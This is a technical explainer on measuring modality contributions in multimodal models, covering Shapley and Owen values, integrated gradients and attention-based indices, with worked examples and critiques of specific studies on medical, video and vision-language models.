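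Recording the same facts differently can also change pooled values. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives an example from credit scoring. A borrower has 40 late payments, all more than three months overdue. One lender records the number under three months (0) and the number over three months (40). Another records the total (40) and the number over three months (40). The model also uses an income figure, and any non-zero entry is enough to push its output to nearly 1. In the first version, two entries share the attribution, so payment history gets half. In the second, three entries share it, so payment history gets two thirds. The group value for payment history is one half in both versions.

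In another example, a borrower's late payments increase, which can only raise the predicted risk. But the pooled value for payment history falls from about 1.3 to about 1.2, while the group value stays at 1.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, can give scores for single words without these problems. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it as a two-step procedure that first divides the total among the groups by Shapley value, then divides each group's amount among its members in the same way. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) equivalently describes it as a Shapley value that uses only the orders in which each group's members appear consecutively.

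In the example with one image feature and nine text tokens, the image feature's Owen value is 1/2 and each token's is 1/18. The tokens' values add up to 1/2, which is the text group's value. Owen values within a group always add up to the group's value, as long as the analyst keeps any minus signs when adding them.

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer pooling, since it takes longer and its totals are not proper Shapley values for the groups. With two modalities, the group calculation needs only four scores and no sampling of combinations. For 50 features in five groups, it cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10 trillion.

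The group value seems the better basis for dividing credit between modalities, with Owen values for the detail within each one, because pooled scores depend on how the tokeniser and patch size divide the input. Pooling does have the advantage that it rarely tests the model on an entirely black image, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Someone could also reasonably argue that if a prediction depends on nine words and one patch, the text supplied nine of the ten necessary pieces.

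### What absolute values hide and add

Suppose a model adds up evidence that a patient has fluid around the lung. One feature of the X-ray adds 1 to the log-odds. The report mentions breathlessness, which adds 2, and a recent normal scan, which subtracts 2.

| Pooling rule | Image | Text | Text share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | 0 | 0% | How far did the report as a whole move the prediction? |
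| Sum of absolute values | 1 | 4 | 80% | How much did the parts of the report push in either direction? |
| Mean of absolute values | 1 | 2 | 67% | How much did a typical part of the report push? |

The signed sum equals the group value here because the model is additive. With larger interactions the two can differ, as in the nine-token example, and then only the group value can be used to answer the first question.

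Parcalabescu and Frank use absolute values because they want to know whether the model uses a token, whichever way the token pushes the prediction. In this example, the absolute values correctly show that the model used the report. But the "80% text" score doesn't mean that the report largely determined the prediction, since deleting the whole report would leave the prediction unchanged.

Signed sums are also awkward to turn into percentages. If the text adds 4 and the image subtracts 3, the total is 1, and the shares are 400% and −300%.

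Shapley values are additive only if they keep their signs. Parcalabescu and Frank use additivity to justify adding up scores by modality and averaging them over a dataset, but they don't discuss the fact that taking absolute values removes this property. In the table, the signed values add up to 1, which is how much the inputs changed the prediction, while the absolute values add up to 5.

Absolute sums also depend on how finely the analyst divides the input. If the report's two statements were a single feature, its value would be 0 and the text share would fall from 80% to 0%. In an additive model, splitting a feature can raise its modality's absolute sum but never lower it. This may partly explain why smaller patches mostly raised the image's share in Gapp and colleagues' masking tests, which also added up absolute changes.

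*A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) provides evidence that the signs of Shapley values are informative. The study tested six models on multiple-choice questions about videos and estimated how much each video frame and each word contributed to the logit of the correct answer. A negative Shapley value means that the frame or word lowered that logit.

An absolute sum gives the video the same credit for frames that mislead the model as for frames that help it. On EgoSchema, a dataset of first-person videos, hiding the frames with negative values (35% of frames on average) raised the accuracy of the model VideoLLaMA3 from 70% to 82%. Hiding the frames with positive values lowered the accuracy of another model, LLaVA-Video, from 72% to 46%. This test can't be used to improve a model in practice, because finding the signs requires knowing the correct answers.

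Taking absolute values also makes random error look like contribution. Suppose the image has one feature with a value of 1, and the text has 100 features whose true values are all 0. The estimates for the text features are off by 0.01 on average, some too high and some too low. Their absolute values add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the result is 50% image and 50% text, although the text's true share is 0%.

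Averaging over many examples doesn't remove this error, because the absolute values are positive in every example. Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that the errors average out therefore fails when many features have true values close to zero. It does work for the model that needs one image feature and nine text tokens. For that model, a single pass of the sampling scheme gives the text 100% in eight out of ten orders and 50% in the other two, which averages to the correct pooled share of 90%.

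In the sampling scheme described above, a feature that never changes the output gets exactly 0. The error comes from features that raise the output in some combinations and lower it in others. Using four times as many runs would roughly halve this error and bring the text share in the 100-feature example down to 33%. Adding the signed values within each modality before taking the absolute value would help more. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, leaving about 0.1 in total and a text share of 9%. A simple check is to repeat the calculation with more runs and see whether the shares change.

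The same noise may affect Pollard and Wray's results, although they ran 5,000 combinations per question. They chose that number by testing how quickly the error fell for one model that takes only 10 frames, while VideoLLaMA3 takes 180. They found that frames with extremely similar content could have very different values, and that ranking frames by absolute Shapley value had almost no correlation with Google's Gemini's ranking of their importance. They conclude that the models often focus on irrelevant frames, but noisy estimates would produce the same pattern. If noise is the explanation, the video's summed contribution is too high, especially for models that take many frames.

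### Sum or mean

A video can have far more frames than a question has words, and many small values can add up to a large sum. Pollard and Wray therefore calculated the shares in two ways, treating the video, the question and the answer options as three modalities. One is MM-SHAP's rule, which divides each modality's sum of absolute values by the total. The other first divides each modality's sum by its number of frames or words:

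- M(video) = sum of |φ| over all frames / number of frames
- video share = M(video) / (M(video) + M(question) + M(answers))

They also hid each modality completely and measured the change in accuracy. The table shows the results for two models on 50 EgoSchema questions. InternVideo is an older model that takes 10 frames.

| | Video | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo, share by sum | 20% | 36% | 44% |
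| InternVideo, share by mean | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| InternVideo, change in accuracy when hidden | −14 points | +6 points | −18 points |
| VideoLLaMA3, share by sum | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| VideoLLaMA3, share by mean | 14% | 40% | 46% |
| VideoLLaMA3, change in accuracy when hidden | −26 points | −6 points | −48 points |

For InternVideo, switching from the sum to the mean moves the video from last place to first because the inputs differ in length. The questions had 24 words on average and the five answer options had 109 words in total, so the answers' contribution is spread over about eleven times as many pieces as the video's. For VideoLLaMA3, the same switch halves the video's share, because the video's contribution is spread over 180 frames.

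For VideoLLaMA3, the accuracy test agrees better with the sum than with the mean. Hiding the answer options lowered accuracy most, followed by the video and then the question, the same order as the sum. The mean puts the question far ahead of the video. For InternVideo, neither rule matches the order from the accuracy test. The answer options again mattered most and the video came second, but each rule ranks the question above one of these. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 6 points, but that is only three questions out of 50 and could be chance.

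A mismatch with accuracy doesn't prove that a rule is wrong, because the Shapley values measure changes in the correct answer's logit. If a word raises the logits of all five options equally, it gets credit but has no effect on which option the model picks. This could explain InternVideo's results on another dataset, MVBench, where the question's share was 51% by sum and 48% by mean, but hiding the question changed the outcome by only 2 points. Pollard and Wray also calculated shares for the logits of the wrong options, and the question's share by sum was 52%, almost the same. Measuring the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one would show whether the question helped the model choose.

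Taking the mean can make scores depend on a modality's length, although Pollard and Wray present it as a way to prevent this. Suppose a video and a 10-word question each contribute 1 in total, and every frame of the video shows the same thing. With 10 frames, each frame has a value of 0.1, the same as each word, and the video's share by mean is 50%. With 100 frames, each frame has a value of 0.01 and the video's share by mean falls to 9%, although the model gets the same information from the video. The video's share by sum stays at 50%. Models that take many similar frames should therefore have low values per frame, so these values are weak evidence that the models underuse video.

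Au and colleagues show the same problem in a simulation where the target was the sum of three equally important features plus noise. Two of them were in a group of six features, and the third was in a group of two. The larger group's Shapley value was about twice as high, which is correct. Dividing by group size would make the smaller group look more important, only because the larger one contained four irrelevant features. Other researchers had recommended this division because the smaller of two equally important groups is preferable. That preference is sensible when choosing which data to collect, but the divided score doesn't measure how much a group contributes.

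The mean is useful for comparing single pieces, such as checking whether a typical frame has as much effect as a typical word. It doesn't show how many frames a developer could drop. Removing half of them may not change the answer if they are near-copies, but removing even a few may make the answer wrong if the model needs every frame to follow an action.

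## Gradients added up by modality

Estimating a Shapley value for every pixel and word can take thousands of runs of the model. Gradients take much less computation. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. Standard software computes it for all the input numbers at once, with the same calculation used to train the network. The analyst can then combine the gradients by modality.

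### Three gradient scores

Let f be the model's output, x_i one input number, such as the brightness of a pixel, and r_i its reference value.

- Plain gradient, also called saliency: ∂f/∂x_i, measured at the real input.
- Input times gradient: x_i × ∂f/∂x_i, also measured at the real input.
- Integrated gradients: (x_i − r_i) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight path from the reference to the real input.

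If a model's output is 2a + 5b, the gradients are 2 and 5 for every patient. They measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Input times gradient gives 2a and 5b, the amounts the inputs add to a particular patient's output.

Both scores fail when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example equivalent to f = min(1, x). Raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0, so x gets no credit. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), by the same team, found that whole networks often level off like this, which can leave an important input with a tiny gradient.

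Integrated gradients avoid the problem by measuring the gradient at many points along the way. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1. In symbols, with t running from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input:

IG_i = (x_i − r_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i (r + t(x − r)) dt

The scores always add up to the change in output, f(x) − f(r), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral in steps, which takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations according to Sundararajan and colleagues. Any gap between the sum of the scores and the real change in output is numerical error. When Hussain and colleagues applied the method to one patient's radiology report, the gap was about 0.2% with 50 steps. A small gap is not evidence that the method divided the credit sensibly.

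### Pooling the scores

Summing the signed integrated gradients within each modality preserves completeness, so the image and text totals together equal the change in output. But signed totals are awkward to express as percentages, as the previous section explained, and many analysts sum magnitudes instead.

*MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2023) compares several pooling rules for networks that control simulated household robots. Suppose the image has four scores of 0.3 each, and the text has one score of 0.6 and three of 0.

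| Pooling rule | Image | Text | Image's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 1.2 | 0.6 | 67% |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Largest absolute value | 0.3 | 0.6 | 33% |

Jain and colleagues chose the second rule because it includes every score but gives little weight to a large number of near-zero ones. They applied it to input times gradient at the layer where the networks combine the camera image, the written instructions and the robot's previous action.

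They also scored untrained networks, and the shares were already uneven. In two of the four designs, the previous action accounted for most of the total. This may not be an error, since an untrained network's output still depends on its inputs. But it means that uneven shares may come from the network's design and not from the data, so scoring an untrained copy provides a useful comparison. Wan and colleagues cite a more worrying finding, that some attribution methods give nearly the same results when researchers randomise a network's parameters.

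### One function, several answers

Suppose a model outputs f = min(1, a + b), where a is the only number from the image and b is the only number from the text. Both reference values are 0, and this patient has a = 1 and b = 3. The output is 1 for this patient and 0 at the reference.

| Method | Image (a = 1) | Text (b = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 |
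| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The gradients are 0 because a + b is 4, above the cap of 1, so a small change to either input leaves the output at 1. Multiplying the gradients by the inputs still gives 0.

The leave-one-out effects are 0 for a different reason. Either the text's 3 or the image's 1 is enough to reach the cap alone, though the image only just reaches it.

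The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over both orders of adding the inputs back. The first input added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets half the credit.

Integrated gradients increases both inputs from 0 together, with b growing three times as fast as a. The output reaches its cap a quarter of the way along the path and doesn't change after that, so a gets a credit of 0.25 and b gets 0.75, their values at that point.

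All five calculations are correct and use the same function and reference. The last two disagree because they rest on conflicting ideas of fairness. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a condition called proportionality, which says that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the references are zero, credit should be proportional to the size of each input. Integrated gradients meet this condition, but Shapley values don't.

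Shapley values also satisfy demand monotonicity, which means that if raising an input can never lower the output, raising it never lowers that input's credit. Integrated gradients can violate this condition. For f = min(a, b), again with a = 1 and b = 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to a because it is the smaller input and sets the output, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Raising a to 4 raises the output from 1 to 3, but a's integrated gradient falls from 1 to 0 because b is now the smaller input. The Shapley value of a rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss the original version of this example, call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

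Another difference is that Shapley values with a fixed reference use only inputs that are fully present or fully absent, as *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) points out. Integrated gradients depend on what the model does in between. In the earlier X-ray example, the log-odds were 0 with neither input, 3 with the image, 1 with the text and 6 with both. Let a and b run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). Both of these formulas produce those four scores:

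- 3a + b + 2ab has integrated gradients of 4 for the image and 2 for the text, the same as the Shapley values.
- 3a + b + 2a³b has integrated gradients of 4.5 and 1.5.

So two models can give identical results in every removal test and still have different integrated gradients.

Integrated gradients do have an advantage over pooled Shapley values, which can change when a tokeniser splits the text differently. In the example with the cap of 1, suppose the text's value of 3 comes from three words worth 1 each. Any of the four inputs can reach the cap alone, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25, and the text's pooled value rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The text's integrated gradients add up to 0.75 either way. More generally, for smooth functions, Shapley values approach integrated gradients as each input is divided into smaller and smaller equal parts.

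Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Sarpong and Commey point out that such proofs apply only to a type of method chosen in advance. Shapley values satisfy the same conditions if methods can average over several paths.

Integrated gradients use gradients along the whole path, not only at the real input as Amit and colleagues claim. That criticism applies to the plain gradient. Amit and colleagues are partly right that integrated gradients miss redundancy and synergy, because the method, like Shapley values, includes interactions in the totals but doesn't show them separately.

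### Units, counts and layers

Pixels, words and laboratory values have different units, and this affects the three scores differently. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises by 0.02 for each degree Celsius of body temperature, and a patient's temperature is 39°C (102.2°F).

| Score for temperature | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Input times gradient | 0.78 | 1.14 |
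| Integrated gradients, reference 37°C (98.6°F) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Only integrated gradients give the same score in both units, and only because the reference was converted too. With a reference of 0 in each unit, they would also give 0.78 and 1.14, since 0°C and 0°F are different temperatures. *MvBody* (2025), which predicts Caesarean sections from body scans and medical data, uses black images and zero vectors as references. The meaning of a zero vector depends on how the developers scaled the medical values. The usual standardisation subtracts the average, so a zero vector would then describe an average patient.

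Modalities also differ in how many numbers they contain. *A lightweight triple-modal fusion network for progressive mild cognitive impairment prediction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines two brain scans, each with about 1.2 million volume elements, with seven clinical values. Across this many elements, the small errors discussed in the previous section could add up to a large absolute total. The paper avoids this problem by using integrated gradients only to map important regions within each scan.

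Calculating scores after the encoders, where each modality may have a similar number of features, can reduce the imbalance. Text already requires scoring past the raw input, because a token ID isn't a quantity that can be gradually reduced. But the choice of layer can change the result even when the model and the reference stay the same.

Suppose the text's value b in the capped example comes from an encoder that receives a raw value s and outputs b = max(0, 4s − 1). The reference is s = 0, which gives b = 0, and the real input is s = 1, which gives b = 3. Credit measured after the encoder is still 0.25 for the image and 0.75 for the text. When credit is measured at the raw inputs, the text contributes nothing for the first quarter of the path, so only the image earns credit there. The output reaches its cap when a is 0.4 and b is 0.6, so the image gets 0.4 and the text gets 0.6. The Shapley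 values are 0.5 each at both layers, because they depend only on the start and end points.

Scores measured after the encoders also leave out what the encoders did. If an image encoder has learned to extract very little from an X-ray, the scores can show that later layers made little use of its output, but not where the information was lost.

Another problem is that the path passes through inputs unlike any in the training data. Halfway along, the X-ray is half as bright, every word's vector is halfway to the reference and probably matches no real word, and a yes/no field contains 0.5. Removal tests also use unusual inputs, such as a real report with a black image. But the usual path fades all the modalities together, so it never includes a complete image with no text. Integrated gradients therefore can't show how the model would perform if one modality were missing.

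Averaging over patients can also hide a modality's contribution. If a scan raises the output by 0.4 for one patient and lowers it by 0.4 for another, the signed average is 0. Standardising the data makes this worse because each feature then averages about 0 across patients. In a linear model, the feature's average integrated gradient from a zero reference is therefore also about 0, however heavily the model relies on it. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

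### Changing the share without changing accuracy

*Attribution Regularization for Multimodal Paradigms* (Yerramilli, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2024) measures how much sound and pictures each contribute to a network that classifies video clips. Input times gradient, computed after the encoders and pooled by the square root of the sum of squares, gave audio a 74% share. Training the network with a penalty for unequal shares reduced audio's share to 50%, while accuracy fell only from 42.2% to 42.0%.

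The network may have learned to use the pictures more without benefiting from them. Or it may have learned to produce the required gradients while making decisions in much the same way, since the penalty rewarded it for changing the score itself. Comparing the effect of removing each modality before and after the extra training could help distinguish these explanations, but the study reports no such test.

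### A kidney model that ranks biopsy images last

In *A multi-modal fusion model with enhanced feature representation for chronic kidney disease*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a network on data from 259 patients to predict whether their disease would progress within three years. The inputs were clinical records, urine proteins and metabolites, and kidney biopsy images.

Qiao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the features that represent each modality. The images ranked last among patients whose disease progressed, among those whose disease didn't, and in the whole group. The order of the other three modalities differed each time. The researchers suggest that doctors could therefore perform fewer biopsies.

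The retraining tests support the images' low rank, although the differences are small for 259 patients. The full network's AUROC was 0.887. Retraining without the images lowered it least, to 0.875, compared with 0.864 without the proteins, 0.862 without the clinical records and 0.853 without the metabolites.

The suggestion about biopsies doesn't follow from either result. The clinical records included the pathological diagnosis, which doctors normally get from a biopsy, so a network that wasn't given the images may still have used what the biopsy revealed. A fair test would remove everything learned from the biopsy, but it would still measure only the biopsy's value for this prediction, and doctors also use biopsies to choose treatments.

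### Intensive-care data and learned weights

*PiCME* (Golovanevsky, Mahableshwarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared integrated gradients with a network's learned weights for five types of hospital data. In the first training stage, encoders learned to give similar embeddings to different data from the same patient, and the network learned a weight for each data type. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict death in hospital and 25 medical conditions, and calculated integrated gradients on the joined embeddings.

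The last column below shows the AUROC for predicting death when the team trained a standard network from scratch without the data type in that row. With all five types, the AUROC was 0.732.

| Data type | Learned weight | Integrated gradients, death | Integrated gradients, conditions | AUROC without it, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.297 | 0.264 | 0.336 | not reported |
| Radiology reports | 0.245 | 0.249 | 0.122 | not reported |
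| Demographics | 0.187 | 0.237 | 0.250 | 0.710 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.172 | 0.184 | 0.207 | 0.730 |
| Time series (vital signs and lab results) | 0.100 | 0.066 | 0.086 | 0.669 |

Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that the gradients agree with the learned weights. The two rankings of the modalities are identical for predicting death, but radiology reports fall from second place to fourth for the medical conditions.

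The retraining results are harder to reconcile with the scores. Time series have the lowest weight and the lowest integrated gradients, but leaving them out causes the largest of the three performance drops the paper reports. The contrast is even greater in the paper's best network, which uses the learned weights to scale each data type. Its AUROC for predicting death was 0.769 with all five types and 0.628 without time series, although the second figure varied widely between training runs.

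One possible explanation is that the integrated gradients were computed on a different network, apparently a classifier that used the embeddings from the first training stage. Leaving the time series out of classifiers of that type made no clear difference (0.614 with them and 0.630 without), so the low score may be correct for that classifier. But it doesn't show that time series are unimportant for predicting death, or that a learned weight of 10% means a 10% contribution.

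### Three gradient methods averaged into one score

In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) predicted children's cognitive test scores from three types of brain scan. Each type has its own network, which also receives information such as the child's age, family income and the scanner used. A regression then combines the networks' predictions.

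The team calculated plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients for each network. For each method, they averaged the signed scores over participants, took the absolute values and rescaled them from 0 to 1. They then averaged the results across the three methods.

Averaging the three methods gives less protection against a faulty one than it seems to, because two of them produced nearly the same results. Integrated gradients and input times gradient had a correlation of at least 0.96 in the configurations the team examined closely, while the plain gradients gave different results. The agreement between the first two is expected. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) notes that integrated gradients behave much like input times gradient in many deep networks, and the two are identical in a linear model with a zero reference.

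The scores also can't show whether the scan features mattered more than the non-scan features, because Rahman and colleagues rescaled the two groups separately. Under each method, the top feature in each group scores 1, however different the original scores were. They state this limit and also warn that positive and negative scores can cancel out when averaged.

The scanner came first among the non-scan inputs in all 27 sets of results. The networks may rely on differences between machines, which would be a serious concern, but the method also favours the scanner in two ways. First, each scanner has its own yes/no column, and the team added up the columns' scores. The data came from 21 sites, so there were probably at least 21 columns, against one for age. Second, age and income were standardised, and in two of the three networks they enter only at a final linear layer, so their signed integrated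 gradients should nearly cancel across participants. Those of a column containing only 0s and 1s don't cancel this way.

The team compared the combined model with separately trained ones. Combining scans raised R², the share of variation in test scores that a model explains, by 0.005 to 0.033 over the best single network. For overall cognition, the best combination reached 0.367, against 0.249 for a model without the regional scan features. This is good evidence that the scans add information. But the team didn't remove a type of scan from the finished model or retrain it without the scanner columns, so the results don't show how much the model relies on any one type of scan or on the scanner columns.

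### Using gradients within a modality

For one patient with fluid around the lung, Hussain and colleagues applied integrated gradients only to the words of the report. "Effusion", the medical term for the fluid, had the highest total, at 1.10, while "pneumothorax", which the report ruled out, had −0.23.

The modalities were compared by removing each in turn. The predicted probability was 0.9995 with both inputs, 0.9994 with the report alone and 0.6558 with the X-ray alone. The report alone was therefore enough to produce almost the same probability as both inputs, and the gradients identified the words behind this text-only prediction.

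## Counting attention by modality

A transformer computes attention weights every time it runs, so an analyst can compute a modality score from them without removing an input or calculating a gradient. The usual score is attention mass, the total weight on one modality's tokens. It measures where the model collects information, which can differ a lot from how much the prediction depends on each modality.

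### From attention weights to a score

Each transformer layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. In a language model, a head updates each token with information from that token and earlier ones, in three steps:

1. The head compares a vector from the receiving token, called the query, with a vector from each available token, called the key. This gives each available token a matching score.
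2. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which are positive and add up to 1.
3. The head multiplies another vector from each token, called the value, by that token's weight, and adds the results to the receiving token's vector.

The weight that receiving token i gives to token j is the softmax over j of (query i · key j)/√d, where d is the number of dimensions in each query and key vector.

Suppose the available tokens are one image patch and two words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the image's attention mass is 67% and the text's is 33%.

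A real model has thousands of such sets of weights, and an analyst has to decide which ones to count and how to combine them.

- **Receiving tokens.** Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, use the attention from every token of the model's answer. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *ClearSight*, use the tokens of the user's instruction, while Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, use only the final token.
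- **Layers and heads.** All three studies average over heads, but Wu and colleagues also average over pairs of layers at the start, middle and end of the network.
- **The start token.** Many models put a special marker at the start of the input, and it often collects a lot of attention whatever the input is. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, set its weight to zero. Yin and colleagues count the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) separately from the user's text. Wu and colleagues' algorithm doesn't specify whether the start token counts as text.
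- **Total or average.** A modality's total weight favours modalities with many tokens, and dividing by the number of tokens removes that advantage. Shapley scores involve the same choice between a sum and a mean.

The choice of layers alone can change whether images receive most of the attention. Wu and colleagues found that in the model LLaVA-1.5, images received 82.5% of the attention in the first two layers and 28.4% in the last two.

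### Two indices of text dominance

Wu and colleagues define two indices. Let A(text) and A(other) be the total attention on text tokens and on the other modality's tokens, and let n(text) and n(other) be the numbers of tokens.

- Modality Dominance Index (MDI) = [A(text) / n(text)] / [A(other) / n(other)]
- Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) = text's share of the attention / text's share of the tokens

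An MDI of 10 means the average text token gets ten times as much attention as the average token of the other modality. An AEI of 10 means text gets ten times the attention it would get if every token received the same amount. For a single example, the two indices are always on the same side of 1, but the AEI has an upper limit. If text makes up 96% of the tokens, its AEI can't exceed about 1.04, even if the other modality gets no attention.

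The team calculated both indices for ten model-benchmark pairs, covering images, video, audio, time series and graphs (networks of linked items, which the model receives as special tokens). The table shows four of these pairs.

| Model and input | Text tokens | Other tokens | Other modality's share, first two layers | Middle two | Last two | MDI, last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, images | 117 | 576 | 82.5% | 40.5% | 28.4% | 15.63 |
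| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 119 | 3,584 | 95.1% | 65.2% | 54.4% | 33.10 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 15 | 2,339 | 89.1% | 52.6% | 50.9% | 157.53 |
| GraphGPT-7B, graphs | 597 | 25 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 14.0% | 0.20 |

Whether text gets more attention than another modality can depend on whether attention is counted per token or in total. In VideoLLaMA3's last layers, a text token gets about 157 times as much attention as a video token, but video gets 50.9% of the total because it has about 150 times as many tokens. In GraphGPT, a graph token gets five times as much attention as a text token, but text gets 86% of the total.

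Wu and colleagues conclude that text dominance is common and typically grows in deeper layers. The MDI was above 1 in the last layers for every pairing except GraphGPT's. The claim about depth has weaker support, since the MDI peaked in the middle layers in four of the ten pairings. Two published MDI values for the model Kimi-VL also look wrong. They are 2.27 for the first layers and 28.39 for the last, but the average weights per token in the paper's appendix give about 8.5 and 2.8. If the appendix is right, text's lead in Kimi-VL shrinks with depth.

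### What happens when tokens are repeated

To find out why text gets more attention per token, Wu and colleagues left the text unchanged and repeated the other modality's tokens five and ten times, which added no new content.

| MDI in the last two layers | Original | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs (GraphGPT) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 |
| Audio (Qwen2-Audio) | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 |
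| Time series (ChatTS) | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 |

With ten copies, GraphGPT switches from favouring graph tokens to text tokens. Wu and colleagues attribute this to dilution, where redundant tokens spread a modality's attention more thinly.

Dilution can change the MDI without changing what information the model uses. Suppose one head puts all its weight on a graph token and another puts all its weight on a text token. Each token averages 0.5 over the two heads, so the MDI is 1. If ten identical copies replace the graph token, the first head gives each copy 0.1, which averages to 0.05, and the MDI rises to 10. But the graph still gets half of the total attention, and the first head still passes on the same information, because the average of ten identical vectors is the same vector.

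In GraphGPT, the graph's total share even seems to have increased. The published AEI of 1.14 with ten copies implies that the graph received about 19% of the attention, up from 14%, while the MDI was moving towards text. (Real repeated tokens are not perfectly identical to the model, since they occupy different positions, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.)

Another experiment removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens before testing it on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images from many academic subjects. Removing tokens at random lowered the MDI in the last layers from 15.63 to 3.49 and accuracy from 33.2% to 30.3%. Keeping the tokens that an existing method, FasterVLM, rated most important lowered the MDI to 3.46, but accuracy rose slightly to 33.7%. The MDI was almost the same whether or not the model had lost useful parts of the image, so here too it mainly reflects the number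 of tokens.

### Where the index and accuracy disagree

Wu and colleagues also tested whether LLaVA-1.5 pays less attention to the image when a question can be answered without it. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions by MDI into five equal groups and measured accuracy with and without the image. Removing the image raised accuracy from 15% to 20% in the group with the lowest MDI and lowered it from 30% to 10% in the group with the highest. Removing the image therefore reduced accuracy most on the questions where the index indicated the strongest text dominance.

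The team interprets this as the model giving the image too little attention when it matters most. But accuracy with the image was twice as high in the highest group as in the lowest, which is hard to reconcile with the model neglecting images there. The index may instead be a poor measure of how much the model uses images.

The evidence is also limited. It comes from one model and one benchmark. The reported group accuracies are multiples of 5%, so each group may contain as few as 20 questions, which would make the 20-point gap a difference of four questions. Wu and colleagues advise caution about this result and describe both indices as diagnostic statistics, not causal measures of a modality's importance.

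### Why attention need not match contribution

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight, so a token's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as its weight. In the earlier example, the image patch had a weight of 0.67 and the first word had a weight of 0.24. If the patch's value vector has length 0.1 and the word's has length 1, the patch contributes a vector of length 0.067 and the word contributes one of length 0.24. The word then has the larger effect on the receiving token, although it has about a third of the patch's weight.

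Multiplying the attention weight by the vector's length gives a better score, but it still ignores direction. Two tokens' vectors may cancel out, or a vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use.

Softmax also makes every attention weight positive, so a part of an X-ray that raises the predicted probability of pneumonia can have the same weight as a part that lowers it. Attention mass therefore can't show whether a modality supported the answer or counted against it.

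Attention mass can also credit the wrong modality because information moves between tokens. A word can collect information from an image in an early layer and pass it on in a later one, where attention to that word counts toward the text. Yin and colleagues studied this in LLaVA-1.5 with 500 questions about which objects a photo contains. They multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the model's error with respect to that weight, which estimates how much a small change in the weight would matter. By this measure, the image affected the answer mainly through the words of the instruction, in layers 8 to 15.

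In those middle layers, the instruction tokens gave the image much less total attention than they gave the system prompt and each other. Yin and colleagues conclude that the model underuses the image. The result also shows that the image can have its largest influence in layers where it receives little total attention.

This movement is another possible explanation for LLaVA-1.5's results on MMMU-Pro. When a question depends on the image, the question's words may take in a lot of visual information in the middle layers. The answer tokens could then get that information from those words, which would raise the MDI on exactly the questions that need the image. Nobody has tested this.

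Shanbhag and colleagues tested whether the attention heads that focus most on images matter for the output of PaliGemma, a small vision-language model. Disabling the top 20 of these heads lowered the share of accurate captions from 83% to 66%. The share of questions answered correctly stayed at 68%, and disabling only the top 5 or 10 heads raised it to 72%. So the same heads seem important for one task and unnecessary for another, and their attention weights alone don't reveal the difference. Another AI model judged the captions and answers. The experiment used only 100 to 200 images, and the paper is inconsistent about how many heads the team disabled in each trial.

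### Attention sinks

Some tokens receive a lot of attention but contribute almost nothing to the prediction. Researchers first described these "attention sinks" in language models, where they are often the start token or punctuation marks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, also found them among image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, certain patches received high weights whichever word the model was processing. For instance, a background patch might get as much attention for "knife" as for "cup".

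Kang and colleagues identified these patches by extremely large values at a few positions in their internal vectors. LLaVA-1.5-7B has two such positions, out of thousands, and the start token has extreme values at the same two. This suggests that image sinks arise from a mechanism the model inherited from its underlying language model.

The team then blocked the text tokens from receiving anything from the sink patches. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches lowered it significantly. The sinks had little effect because their value vectors are small. When the team multiplied each attention weight by its corresponding value vector, the sinks contributed much less than other patches despite their high weights.

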